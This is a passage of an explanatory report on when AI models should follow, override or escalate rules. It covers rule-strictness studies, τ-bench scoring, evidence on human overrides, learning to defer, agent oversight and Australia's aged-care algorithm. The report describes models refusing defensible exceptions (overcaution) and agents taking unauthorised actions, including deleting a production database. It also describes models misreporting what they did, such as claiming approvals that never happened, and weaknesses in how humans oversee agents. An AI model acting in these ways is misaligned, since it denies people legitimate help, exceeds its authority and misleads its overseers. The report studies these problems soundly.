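DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues partly accept this. They say strictness may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people, and that professionals may stay closer to policy than the public does.

The torn shirt is a better case against the models. A shop that wants shirts back in their original condition is presumably worried about customers damaging them, and this customer is returning the shirt as it arrived. Many of the people who accepted the return may have thought they were applying the policy sensibly. The experiment therefore mixes refusals to break a rule with failures to understand one, and only the failures to understand are clearly mistakes.

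Human flexibility can also be little more than inconsistency. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an exercise that 61 US federal judges had already done, which was to choose which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, close to chance. The judges did not favor the sympathetic party, so compassion does not explain their departures from the law.

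Posner and Saran note that some of the judges may have been using discretion properly, since half the versions involved a loose legal standard instead of a firm rule. They add that legal realists think such departures can help the law develop and keep public support. That may be true of judges in general, but the result here was so close to chance that it is hard to see a deliberate policy behind it.

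### Do newer models still refuse?

The flour experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. The nearest test is in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which used 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust, unfairly applied or imposed without proper authority, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Eighteen model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, declined to help in 75.4% of these cases.

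The models showed some ability to tell defensible requests from indefensible ones, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade a fair rule. In more than half of the defensible requests, they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed, though they often still refused. Grok 4 helped with the most defensible requests, at 58.0%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at telling good exceptions from bad ones.

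Some refusals had other grounds, since more than half of the defensible requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself. The models still declined 59.6% of the rest. Helping a stranger get around a landlord's rule also differs from granting an exception to your own employer's policy. The results suggest that strictness has lasted into 2026, but they don't show how a current model would handle the shirt.

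How strictly a model follows rules also depends on how someone describes the case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on moral dilemmas and found that newer releases from most developers kept more closely to rules such as "do not break the law". They also varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering or turning the victims into family members. Most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, though newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than those companies' older ones. If the effect carries over to office work, a supplier who writes that his staff will go unpaid might get a different answer from one who just sends the invoice.

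### How a customer-service test is scored

The evidence that models follow rules too loosely comes mainly from benchmarks that give an agent a whole procedure to follow. The best known are the τ-bench tests, in which an agent gets a company's written policy and a set of software tools, then deals with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in the second version, τ²-bench, requires the agent either to refuse a request that breaks the policy or to carry out a permitted one correctly.

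*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses 50 of the airline tasks and sets out the scoring:

score = (database correct) × (required facts given to the customer)

Each term is 1 or 0. The software creates the correct database by replaying the actions that the test's designers chose on a fresh copy, and the agent's database must match the result exactly. A language model also judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but that judgment doesn't affect the score.

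Suppose the policy tells the agent to read out the cancellation details and wait for the customer to agree. An agent that cancels without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, so both score 1. This gap in the scoring is large, because *PolicyGuard* (2026) finds that about two-thirds of the airline requirements concern procedure, such as getting consent, looking something up first or doing things in the right order.

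Testers also report Pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task. GPT-5 passed 60% of airline attempts and had a Pass^4 of 44%. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, Pass^4 would have been only 0.6⁴, or 13%. The model was therefore dependable on some tasks and repeatedly failed others.

### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined the τ-bench conversations that had counted as successes. They checked for six kinds of fault, including forbidden actions, misstated policies, invented data and agents' claims to have done things they had not.

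| Share of attempts | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without fault | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About a quarter of GPT-5's successes and three-quarters of Mistral's contained at least one fault. A language model identified the faults, but the researchers checked all 131 airline successes marked as faulty by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. Faults include quoting a wrong price as well as skipping a step. Actions that broke the policy were the largest group of GPT-5's faults in the airline tasks, at 35%.

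Some apparent failures are caused by a poorly written policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on an unclear clause. Under the policy, customers with the cheapest tickets cannot change flights but can upgrade, and customers with better tickets can change flights. The policy does not say whether a customer may upgrade in order to change flights. A later revision of the benchmark allows this in one task and forbids it in another.

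In two of the seven tasks, the agents lost marks for being too strict. They would not pay compensation until the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, which is a natural reading of the clause, but the designers expected them to pay. The agents succeeded once in 24 attempts. However, leaving out all seven tasks raises GPT-5's success rate only from 60.0% to 64.5%, so unclear wording accounts for a small part of its failures.

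Newer models do much better on the older tests. *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 paper from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It also introduces a harder banking test, in which the agent must find the relevant procedures among 698 documents. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of those tasks. In a separate run of the test by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the best score is 51.3% (*τ³-Banking Benchmark*). In many of the failed tasks, the model did not find the right document. But Sierra also describes models that did everything required and then did something the customer had not authorised, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

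Other tests cover a wider range of work. *SOP-Bench* (2025) is built on industrial operating procedures. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis added to its main index in September 2026, has 657 tasks from finance, sales, human resources and other departments. AutomationBench-AA scores rule-following more strictly than τ-bench does. An agent that completes eight of ten objectives gets 0.8, but a single guardrail breach reduces the task's score to zero. GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5%. It completed every objective without a breach in 41.6% of tasks, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. The remaining tasks include unfinished work as well as breaches, so these figures do not measure how often the models broke rules.

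Harmful actions by agents also happen outside benchmarks: in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company.

### Why one model can be both

In the flour scenario, the model sees the rule and the breach together and is asked directly whether to go ahead, so it only has to compare $10.01 with $10. In a long task, nobody points out that a rule is about to be broken. The agent has to remember that a step is due while it is busy with something else, and skipping the step produces no number that looks wrong. An invoice agent asked whether to pay $10,001 without the manager's approval will probably refuse. The same agent, told to clear a backlog of 40 invoices, might pay one before the match without considering whether it should.

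Training may add to the problem. A developer who trained a model on scores like τ-bench's would reward it for leaving the database in the correct final state but would not penalize it for skipping a required confirmation. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

A model can also retain a rule but get the facts wrong. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small models handled refunds under a rule that anything over $200 needed a manager's approval. After releasing one large approved refund, some of them released a similar one without approval. One model's closing summary listed refunds of $2,150 and $2,400 as approved by a manager, although only one was, because the model had retained the rule but carried the approval over from one case to the next.

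*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes leading models misjudging rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". A model that loses track of B will look too strict, and one that loses track of C will look too lenient, though neither is strict or lenient in general. A rule engine developed by Aethis for such cases beat three leading models on 949 legal test cases, but Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis and so have an interest in the result.

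Strictness about limits and carelessness about steps therefore need different remedies. Training a model on the exceptions people make might get it to buy the flour, but would not get it to ask for consent. Checking the order of steps, as AgentLTL does, would catch omissions that comparing databases misses. In *PolicyGuard*, a second check by the same model before the agent acted raised Pass^4 on the airline tasks by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

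The agent's design also matters. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had the whole policy in its instructions with one whose software tracked its place in the procedure. With the second design, the small and now old GPT-4o-mini followed policy better than the larger GPT-4o did with the first. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had models build customer-service agents. The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tests, while agents designed by experts passed 82.2%.

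Cao's comparison of the airline and retail tasks suggests that software should enforce steps. The retail policy also has unclear clauses, but they caused no failures because the retail tools contain 32 checks and block most further changes once an order has been modified. The airline tools contain 18 checks, and the airline policy warns agents that the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. The airline policy is also more complicated, so Cao cannot say how much of the difference in failures comes from the tools.

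If the firm locked the payment tool until the match succeeded, an agent could no longer skip the match, but the software would be as strict as any model in the flour experiment. It would block an invoice that differed from its order by $10.01 as well as one that differed by $5,000, and a clerk would have to look at both.

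## When should a model override a rule, and when should it pass the case to a person?

A model should override a rule only if it is almost certain that an exception is justified, and only if the people responsible for the rule have authorised it to make that exception. In less certain cases, it should follow the rule or ask a person. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how often the person would get the answer right.

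### What exceptions are worth

Nobody can write a rule for every case, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who ran the flour experiment, use the economics of contracts to explain why. A complete contract would state what each side owes in every possible situation, but foreseeing and negotiating them all costs too much. People also leave some gaps on purpose. For example, an athlete with a hidden injury may avoid asking for an injury clause because the request would reveal the injury.

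Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with "no faster than 55 miles an hour", while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with "no faster than is reasonable". A rule costs more to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but a standard costs more to apply because that work is done in each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Suppose a firm needs $600 of staff time to write and test a rule for prompt-payment discounts, and $15 to judge a discount by hand. The rule pays for itself after 40 discounts, which takes less than ten months if a discount arrives every week and 40 years if one arrives every year.

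Kaplow distinguishes when a rule's content is decided from how detailed the rule is. A crude limit catches cases it shouldn't and misses others because it is simple, so a firm can often fix it by writing a more detailed rule instead of giving someone discretion.

A language model changes part of this calculation because it can apply a standard for a few cents per invoice. But a supplier still can't look up the answer before sending the invoice, and the firm can't be sure of it either. With a rule, two suppliers with the same $12 gap get the same result, and both can predict it. A fixed limit also gives nobody a reason to invent a story. This matters especially with language models, because Sauter and Schirmer found that how someone describes a case can shift a model's judgment.

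### Who may waive the rule

An exception can be sensible even though the model has no right to make it.

Legal limits bind the firm itself. If sanctions law forbids paying a certain company, the finance director can't waive the ban, so she can't authorise a model to waive it either. If the model detects that the payee may be a different company from the one on the sanctions list, it should hold the payment and pass the case to a person, because it is unclear whether the ban applies.

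Whoever sets a company policy can make exceptions to it or let others make them. The finance director set the $10,000 approval limit, so she could, for example, authorise the model to pay the monthly rent of $10,400 without the manager's approval. Without that permission, a model that skips the manager exceeds its authority, even if the payment is correct.

Some rules only stand in for a purpose that is harder to test. "Original condition" stands in for "the customer didn't damage it", and the $10 tolerance stands in for "we pay only what we owe". The argument for letting a model depart from a rule's wording is strongest for these rules, because the model can sometimes check the purpose directly, for instance by finding the surcharge in the supplier's contract.

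A rule's wording does not always show which of these it is. An income limit for food stamps, for example, could come from a statute or from an agency's own policy. People should therefore label each rule in advance, in a place the model can't edit, instead of having the model classify the rules as Khan's prompt does.

### The three choices in numbers

Suppose a regular supplier sends an invoice for $2,000 more than the purchase order and explains in the covering email that a site manager asked for extra work. The finance director has authorised the model to accept such explanations. Let *q* be the probability that the exception is justified.

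- Following the rule means refusing the extra amount. If the exception was justified, this costs the firm $200 in late fees and staff time, so the expected cost is 200*q*.
- Overriding the rule means paying. If the exception was not justified, the firm loses $2,000, so the expected cost is 2,000(1 − *q*).
- Escalating costs $15 of a reviewer's time. If the reviewer is always right, it costs nothing more.

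With no reviewer available, the model should override when 2,000(1 − *q*) < 200*q*, which means when *q* is above 2,000/2,200, or about 0.91. With a perfect reviewer, escalating is cheaper than following the rule when

15 < 200*q*, so *q* > 0.075,

and cheaper than overriding it when

15 < 2,000(1 − *q*), so *q* < 0.9925.

The model should therefore decide alone only at the extremes.

This is a version of the reject option, which Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out for pattern-recognition systems. A system should decline to answer when its expected error costs more than declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest case, in which every error costs 1, declining costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that the answer is yes. The system says yes if *p* is above 1 − *c*, says no if *p* is below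 *c*, and otherwise declines. The invoice thresholds have the same form, but the costs are unequal, so the lower threshold is 15/200 and the upper is 1 − 15/2,000. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that a system should never decline if declining costs more than the expected error of always answering.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of justified exceptions and wrongly grants 10% of unjustified ones. Escalating then costs

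15 + 0.1 × 200*q* + 0.1 × 2,000(1 − *q*) = 215 − 180*q*.

This is less than 200*q* when *q* > 215/380, or about 0.57. It is less than 2,000(1 − *q*) when *q* < 1,785/1,820, or about 0.98. Here are the expected costs at several values of *q*:

| *q* | Follow | Override | Escalate, perfect reviewer | Escalate, 10% errors | Cheapest with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 | $1,900 | $15 | $206 | Follow |
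| 0.30 | $60 | $1,400 | $15 | $161 | Follow |
| 0.70 | $140 | $600 | $15 | $89 | Escalate |
| 0.95 | $190 | $100 | $15 | $44 | Escalate |
| 0.99 | $198 | $20 | $15 | $37 | Override |

At *q* = 0.30, a perfect reviewer saves the firm $45 compared with refusing, while the fallible one costs it an extra $101. Almost all of the difference between the two reviewers comes from wrong approvals, which are ten times as expensive as wrong refusals. If the reviewer made only wrong refusals, the lower threshold would be 0.08 instead of 0.57. A firm that wants to save money by escalating should therefore first stop its reviewers from approving claims they haven't checked. If reviewers' error rates in both directions exceed about 46%, escalating is never the cheapest choice.

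The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on how hard the case is or what the model recommended. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, because people also make more mistakes on hard cases, and a reviewer who sees the model's reasoning may repeat its mistake.

### Learning where people do better

Chow's rule assigns a single penalty to handing over a case. Learning to defer also takes account of what the person would probably decide. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this approach, which includes human experts' decisions in the loss that the system tries to minimise.

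Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on both handwritten delivery notes and foreign tax codes, while the clerks are right 95% of the time on the notes and 70% on the codes. A reject option based on the model's confidence would treat the two alike, but a system that has learned from the clerks' past decisions would send the notes to the clerks and leave the codes to the model.

Early methods trained the model and the deferral rule together. A firm that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, so methods that leave the model fixed and learn only when to defer are more practical. Both kinds of method normally need past cases with known correct answers.

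Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that starts without such a set and learns while it works. The system needs a measure of the model's confidence, such as how many answers agree when it asks the model the same question several times. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, so the system has to learn how often the model is right at each level of agreement. It learns this only from the cases it sends to experts.

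### When the estimate of *q* is wrong

All these thresholds assume that the model's estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the exceptions it rates at 0.9 are justified. Suppose it rates 100 claims at 0.995. The expected loss from paying each claim is $10, less than the $15 cost of a review, so it pays them all without review. If only 95 are justified, the firm loses $10,000 on the other five. A perfect reviewer could have checked all 100 for $1,500. Estimates that are too low also cost money. If the model rates 100 claims at 0.05 and half of them are justified, refusing them all costs $10,000.

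The estimates only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of a threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. With a perfect reviewer, confusing ratings of 0.3 and 0.6 does no harm because both lead to escalation, but confusing 0.95 with 0.995 does harm because the threshold lies between them.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. A firm processing invoices, for example, might require more certainty to override a rule when the supplier is new than when the firm has paid that supplier for years.

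Bad calibration can also go undetected. Nobody checks the answers a system accepts from the model, and a few lucky early results can lead it to accept answers at a confidence level where the model isn't accurate enough. The system then stops sending those cases to experts, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. By their formula, with 50,000 rounds expected, the assumed accuracy is only 52% after experts have confirmed 20 answers out of 20, and 94% after 200 out of 200. A simpler remedy is to send a small random share of confident cases to a person.

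A model's ability to identify its own doubtful cases can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For a firm that handles 50,000 invoices a year, that difference would mean 4,800 extra reviews.

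Suppliers can change *q* too. Suppose 100 suppliers truthfully write that a site manager asked for extra work, and the model learns to accept that explanation. If more than ten other suppliers notice that it works and copy it when it isn't true, fewer than 91% of these claims are justified. The model should then stop overriding the rule, even where no reviewer is available. Its estimate was correct at first, but making the exception attracted false claims.

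### When reviewers are overloaded

A reviewer's time costs more than $15 if other cases are waiting. Saketos and colleagues build this into the threshold by having their system compare the expected cost of a wrong answer with the full cost of one more referral, including the delay it adds for later cases. If a backlog raises that full cost from $15 to $60 in the invoice example, a perfect reviewer should see only cases with *q* between 0.30 and 0.97. If the full cost rises above about $182, the reviewer should see no cases.

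They tested their method on mathematics and medical questions. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it was necessary for good results once questions began to pile up. They assume that the experts are always right, so their results do not cover experts who make mistakes when they rush.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, models a person's accuracy as the work accumulates, first rising with practice and then falling with fatigue. In the invoice example, if a tired reviewer's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the range worth escalating shrinks from 0.57–0.98 to 0.74–0.97. A firm that reacts to a difficult month by escalating more cases could therefore make worse decisions.

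### Do people improve outcomes when they override algorithms?

The 10% error rate is an assumption. The best field evidence on the quality of human overrides comes from hiring, bail and retail. In all three, people did worse on average than the algorithm they overrode.

#### Hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the researchers mainly measured how long each new worker stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

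They then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test available. An exception meant hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Some managers had more opportunities for exceptions than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has hired one yellow ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have counted as six, so her rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

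Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter. A more direct comparison used higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. In this group, applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them but only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and the 4% estimate is imprecise. The exceptions also didn't bring in noticeably more productive workers, at least in the six firms that measured output.

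The study was observational, since nobody assigned managers a level of discretion. The researchers also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had declined. But the pattern held in months with enough green applicants to fill every job. The researchers warn that managers may have more useful knowledge when the work is complex or involves a team.

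#### Bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its release recommendations and more than half of its detention recommendations.

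A judge who releases more people will have more defendants who miss court or get arrested again, even if she picks them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the algorithm released the 80% it ranked least risky. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

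Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for similar defendants, so override rates alone would not have identified them. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release.

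#### Retail

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where letting merchants override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that new products have little sales history, so merchants may know things that aren't yet in the tool's data.

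#### What this means for a model

These results show that an override helps when the person making it knows something relevant that the first decision left out, and that people often believe they know such a thing when they don't. The same test can apply when a model overrides a written rule. The $10 tolerance doesn't account for the supplier's contract, so a model that has found the agreed surcharge there has relevant new information, while a model that has only read a persuasive email may not.

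The studies are also evidence against using one override policy for all staff. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the right amount of human discretion depends on people's skill. A firm could track how well each reviewer's decisions turn out, send difficult cases to the best reviewers and limit the discretion of the others.

### How well do people review agents?

The judges and managers were overriding a single score. Reviewing an agent's work is harder because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that 74% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey relied mainly on human evaluation, so the quality of this review matters.

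*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. So a firm can't estimate its reviewers' error rate by asking how sure they are.

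*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. They did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits or planning the work with it. They used agents often and had good resources, so people elsewhere may well find oversight harder.

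Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's work missed small but important errors when they had a long log of its steps. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

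If an agent asks for approval too often, users may stop reviewing its actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, in some cases because users had switched off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. In one of these, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Since these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often approval works.

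Reviewers also need to see what an agent did along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates reviewing the code an agent writes from approving the actions it takes, because an action may leave no trace in the code. Similarly, an accounts manager who checks only that an entry is correct would miss that the agent emailed a confidential price list to a supplier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore need to judge an agent's actions while it is working, as well as its final output.

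An escalated invoice should at least come with a question that someone can answer. A reviewer who is asked only "Approve $8,000?" may click yes without checking. The reviewer would know whom to call if the question were "The supplier says that the site manager ordered $2,000 of extra work, and there is no written record of it. Did she?" This is a sensible design, but the interface study is a reason to test it with planted errors before relying on it.

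### Should a model be allowed only to add caution?

Some designers let a model make a process stricter but never looser. The model may hold a payment, ask for another check or escalate a case, but it can't release a payment that a rule has stopped. Fournier and Limonad's loan demonstration works partly this way, since its flow agent can send an approved loan to rejection but never reviews a rejected one.

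This asymmetric rule is a cheap way to protect payments. If the firm in the invoice example never lets the model override the match, the rule costs it money only in cases where *q* is close to 1 and the model would have been right to pay. Sending these to a reviewer costs about $15 each, or $35 if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. But a badly calibrated estimate or a clever email can no longer cause a $2,000 loss by itself. The model can still miss a fraudulent invoice, but the firm is then no worse off than with the match alone.

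The protection is cheap only if someone reviews the escalated cases. Otherwise, every justified exception becomes a refusal and costs $200. Cases are also more likely to go unreviewed if the model escalates freely. At a firm with 50,000 invoices a year, a model that held one in five would create 10,000 reviews at a cost of $150,000, and the few fraudulent invoices would be harder to notice among the rest.

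Allowing a model only to add caution does more harm where caution itself hurts someone. Suppose the benefits agency's costs are reversed, so that a wrongful refusal costs a family $2,000 in missed rent and debt, while a wrongful payment costs the agency $200. If *q* is the probability that the family is entitled to the money, the expected cost is 2,000*q* for refusing and 200(1 − *q*) for paying. Without a reviewer, the agency should therefore pay whenever *q* is above about 0.09. At *q* = 0.5, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000 and paying $100. A model that may only add caution could stop this payment, but it couldn't restore it if a rule had wrongly refused it.

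If a model can refuse claims but can't overturn a rule's refusals, its mistakes add to the rule's. If the rule wrongly refuses 20 valid claims and the model wrongly refuses another 30, 50 families go without money. The model may detect all 20 of the rule's errors, but it can't correct them.

The bail study shows that caution can cause harm without any benefit. When the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated violent arrest, Angelova and colleagues detected no change in misconduct rates at a given release rate. The city's pretrial officers also recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. In the Dutch childcare case, too, families lost money before any official had found a mistake.

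A better version of the rule starts with who would be harmed by a delay. When a supplier sends new bank details, it is safer to hold the money for a day while someone calls the supplier. When a family already receives a benefit, it is usually safer to keep paying while someone checks, provided the agency does not later reclaim large sums for small errors. The model should also be free to escalate a case toward approval or toward denial. It may have no power to grant food stamps to a family one dollar over the legal income limit, but it can tell a caseworker that the income figure seems to include a payment counted twice.

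Holds also need limits, because a hold that nobody reviews has the same effect as a refusal. The agency could require a person to confirm each hold within two days and release the payment if nobody does. It would then have to staff the reviews or accept some wrong payments, instead of leaving families to wait.

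## What happened when Australia barred staff from overriding an aged care algorithm?

Australia had already seen problems when software decided cases without people. Under Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law tied benefits to what people earned in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing. On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to an Ombudsman's report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2021), a legal blog.

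A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions be able to seek review and get explanations in plain language, that the business rules and algorithms be available to the public, and that a body monitor and audit such decisions.

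On 1 November 2025, the Australian government barred staff from changing an algorithm's decisions about home care for older people. Requests for review rose sharply, and a year later the Ombudsman found that the department responsible had administered the system unreasonably. But nobody has measured how often the algorithm's assessment of a person's needs is wrong.

### From an interview to a budget

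The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the Integrated Assessment Tool as a national digital system for deciding what older people need and whether they qualify for subsidised care at home. A case goes through it in five steps:

1. An assessor interviews the person, face to face or by phone, and enters answers about health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor may also use any of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory or depression.
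2. An algorithm turns the answers into a classification.
3. For Support at Home, the main home care programme, a separate algorithm sets the person's priority.
4. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve care, signs the decision.
5. The department allocates funding.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, and three for short-term care.

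Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. The first identifies what the person can do. The second accounts for how well their needs are already met, so someone who cannot shower alone might get a different result if a daughter helps every morning. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complex than it is for others with similar abilities and help.

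Assessors can also type notes, but these do not affect the classification. A fixed formula needs answers in a set format, so it cannot use a sentence such as "she falls when her husband is away" unless the assessor also records the problem in a scored question. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a 2026 Senate hearing that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical". Assessors use the notes to write the person's support plan after the algorithm has set the funding.

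Unlike the learned model that reads invoices, the tool is a fixed algorithm. The same answers produce the same classification, and the formula does not change as it processes cases. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, the department insists that the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. However, the department also describes the algorithm as "built on data from over 22,000 assessments", and the third layer consists of regression equations, which statisticians normally fit to past cases. That layer may therefore resemble a simple risk score, but people settled its formula before using it to decide anyone's funding.

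A wrong classification leads to the wrong amount of funding. Many people first receive interim funding, which is 60% of the approved classification, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). People in the urgent category get full funding at once. Suppose a woman needs care worth $10,000 a quarter and her case is urgent, but the algorithms give her a classification worth $8,000 and a lower priority. She starts with $4,800 a quarter instead of $10,000, even though the funding step works as designed.

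### The override disappears

Assessors could override the tool during a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results. But officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override about a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget.

The ban covers classifications for ongoing home support. Staff may still depart from the algorithm's result to recommend a place in a residential home or certain short-term care, such as end-of-life care. They may not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of Support at Home, because the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level.

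When the ban began, the override button apparently still worked. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that anyone who used it would be prompted to give a reason, and that the department would monitor its use. The ban therefore depended on law and supervision rather than a software lock, such as one that blocks a payment until an invoice matches.

At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, said they checked that assessors had filled in the tool properly. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. Delegates keep formal authority because they sign the decision, but they have real authority only over the accuracy of the answers.

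| Decision right | Who or what holds it for ongoing home support |
|---|---|
| Propose | The assessor, through the answers entered |
| Make | The algorithm, although a delegate signs |
| Block | The delegate, who since June 2026 can send an assessment back for correction |
| Reverse | The department, if the person asks for a review within 28 days |
| Change the rules | The government |

This is close to what Bovens and Zouridis called system-level bureaucracy, except that a trained person still spends up to three hours on a complex case.

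### The department's case

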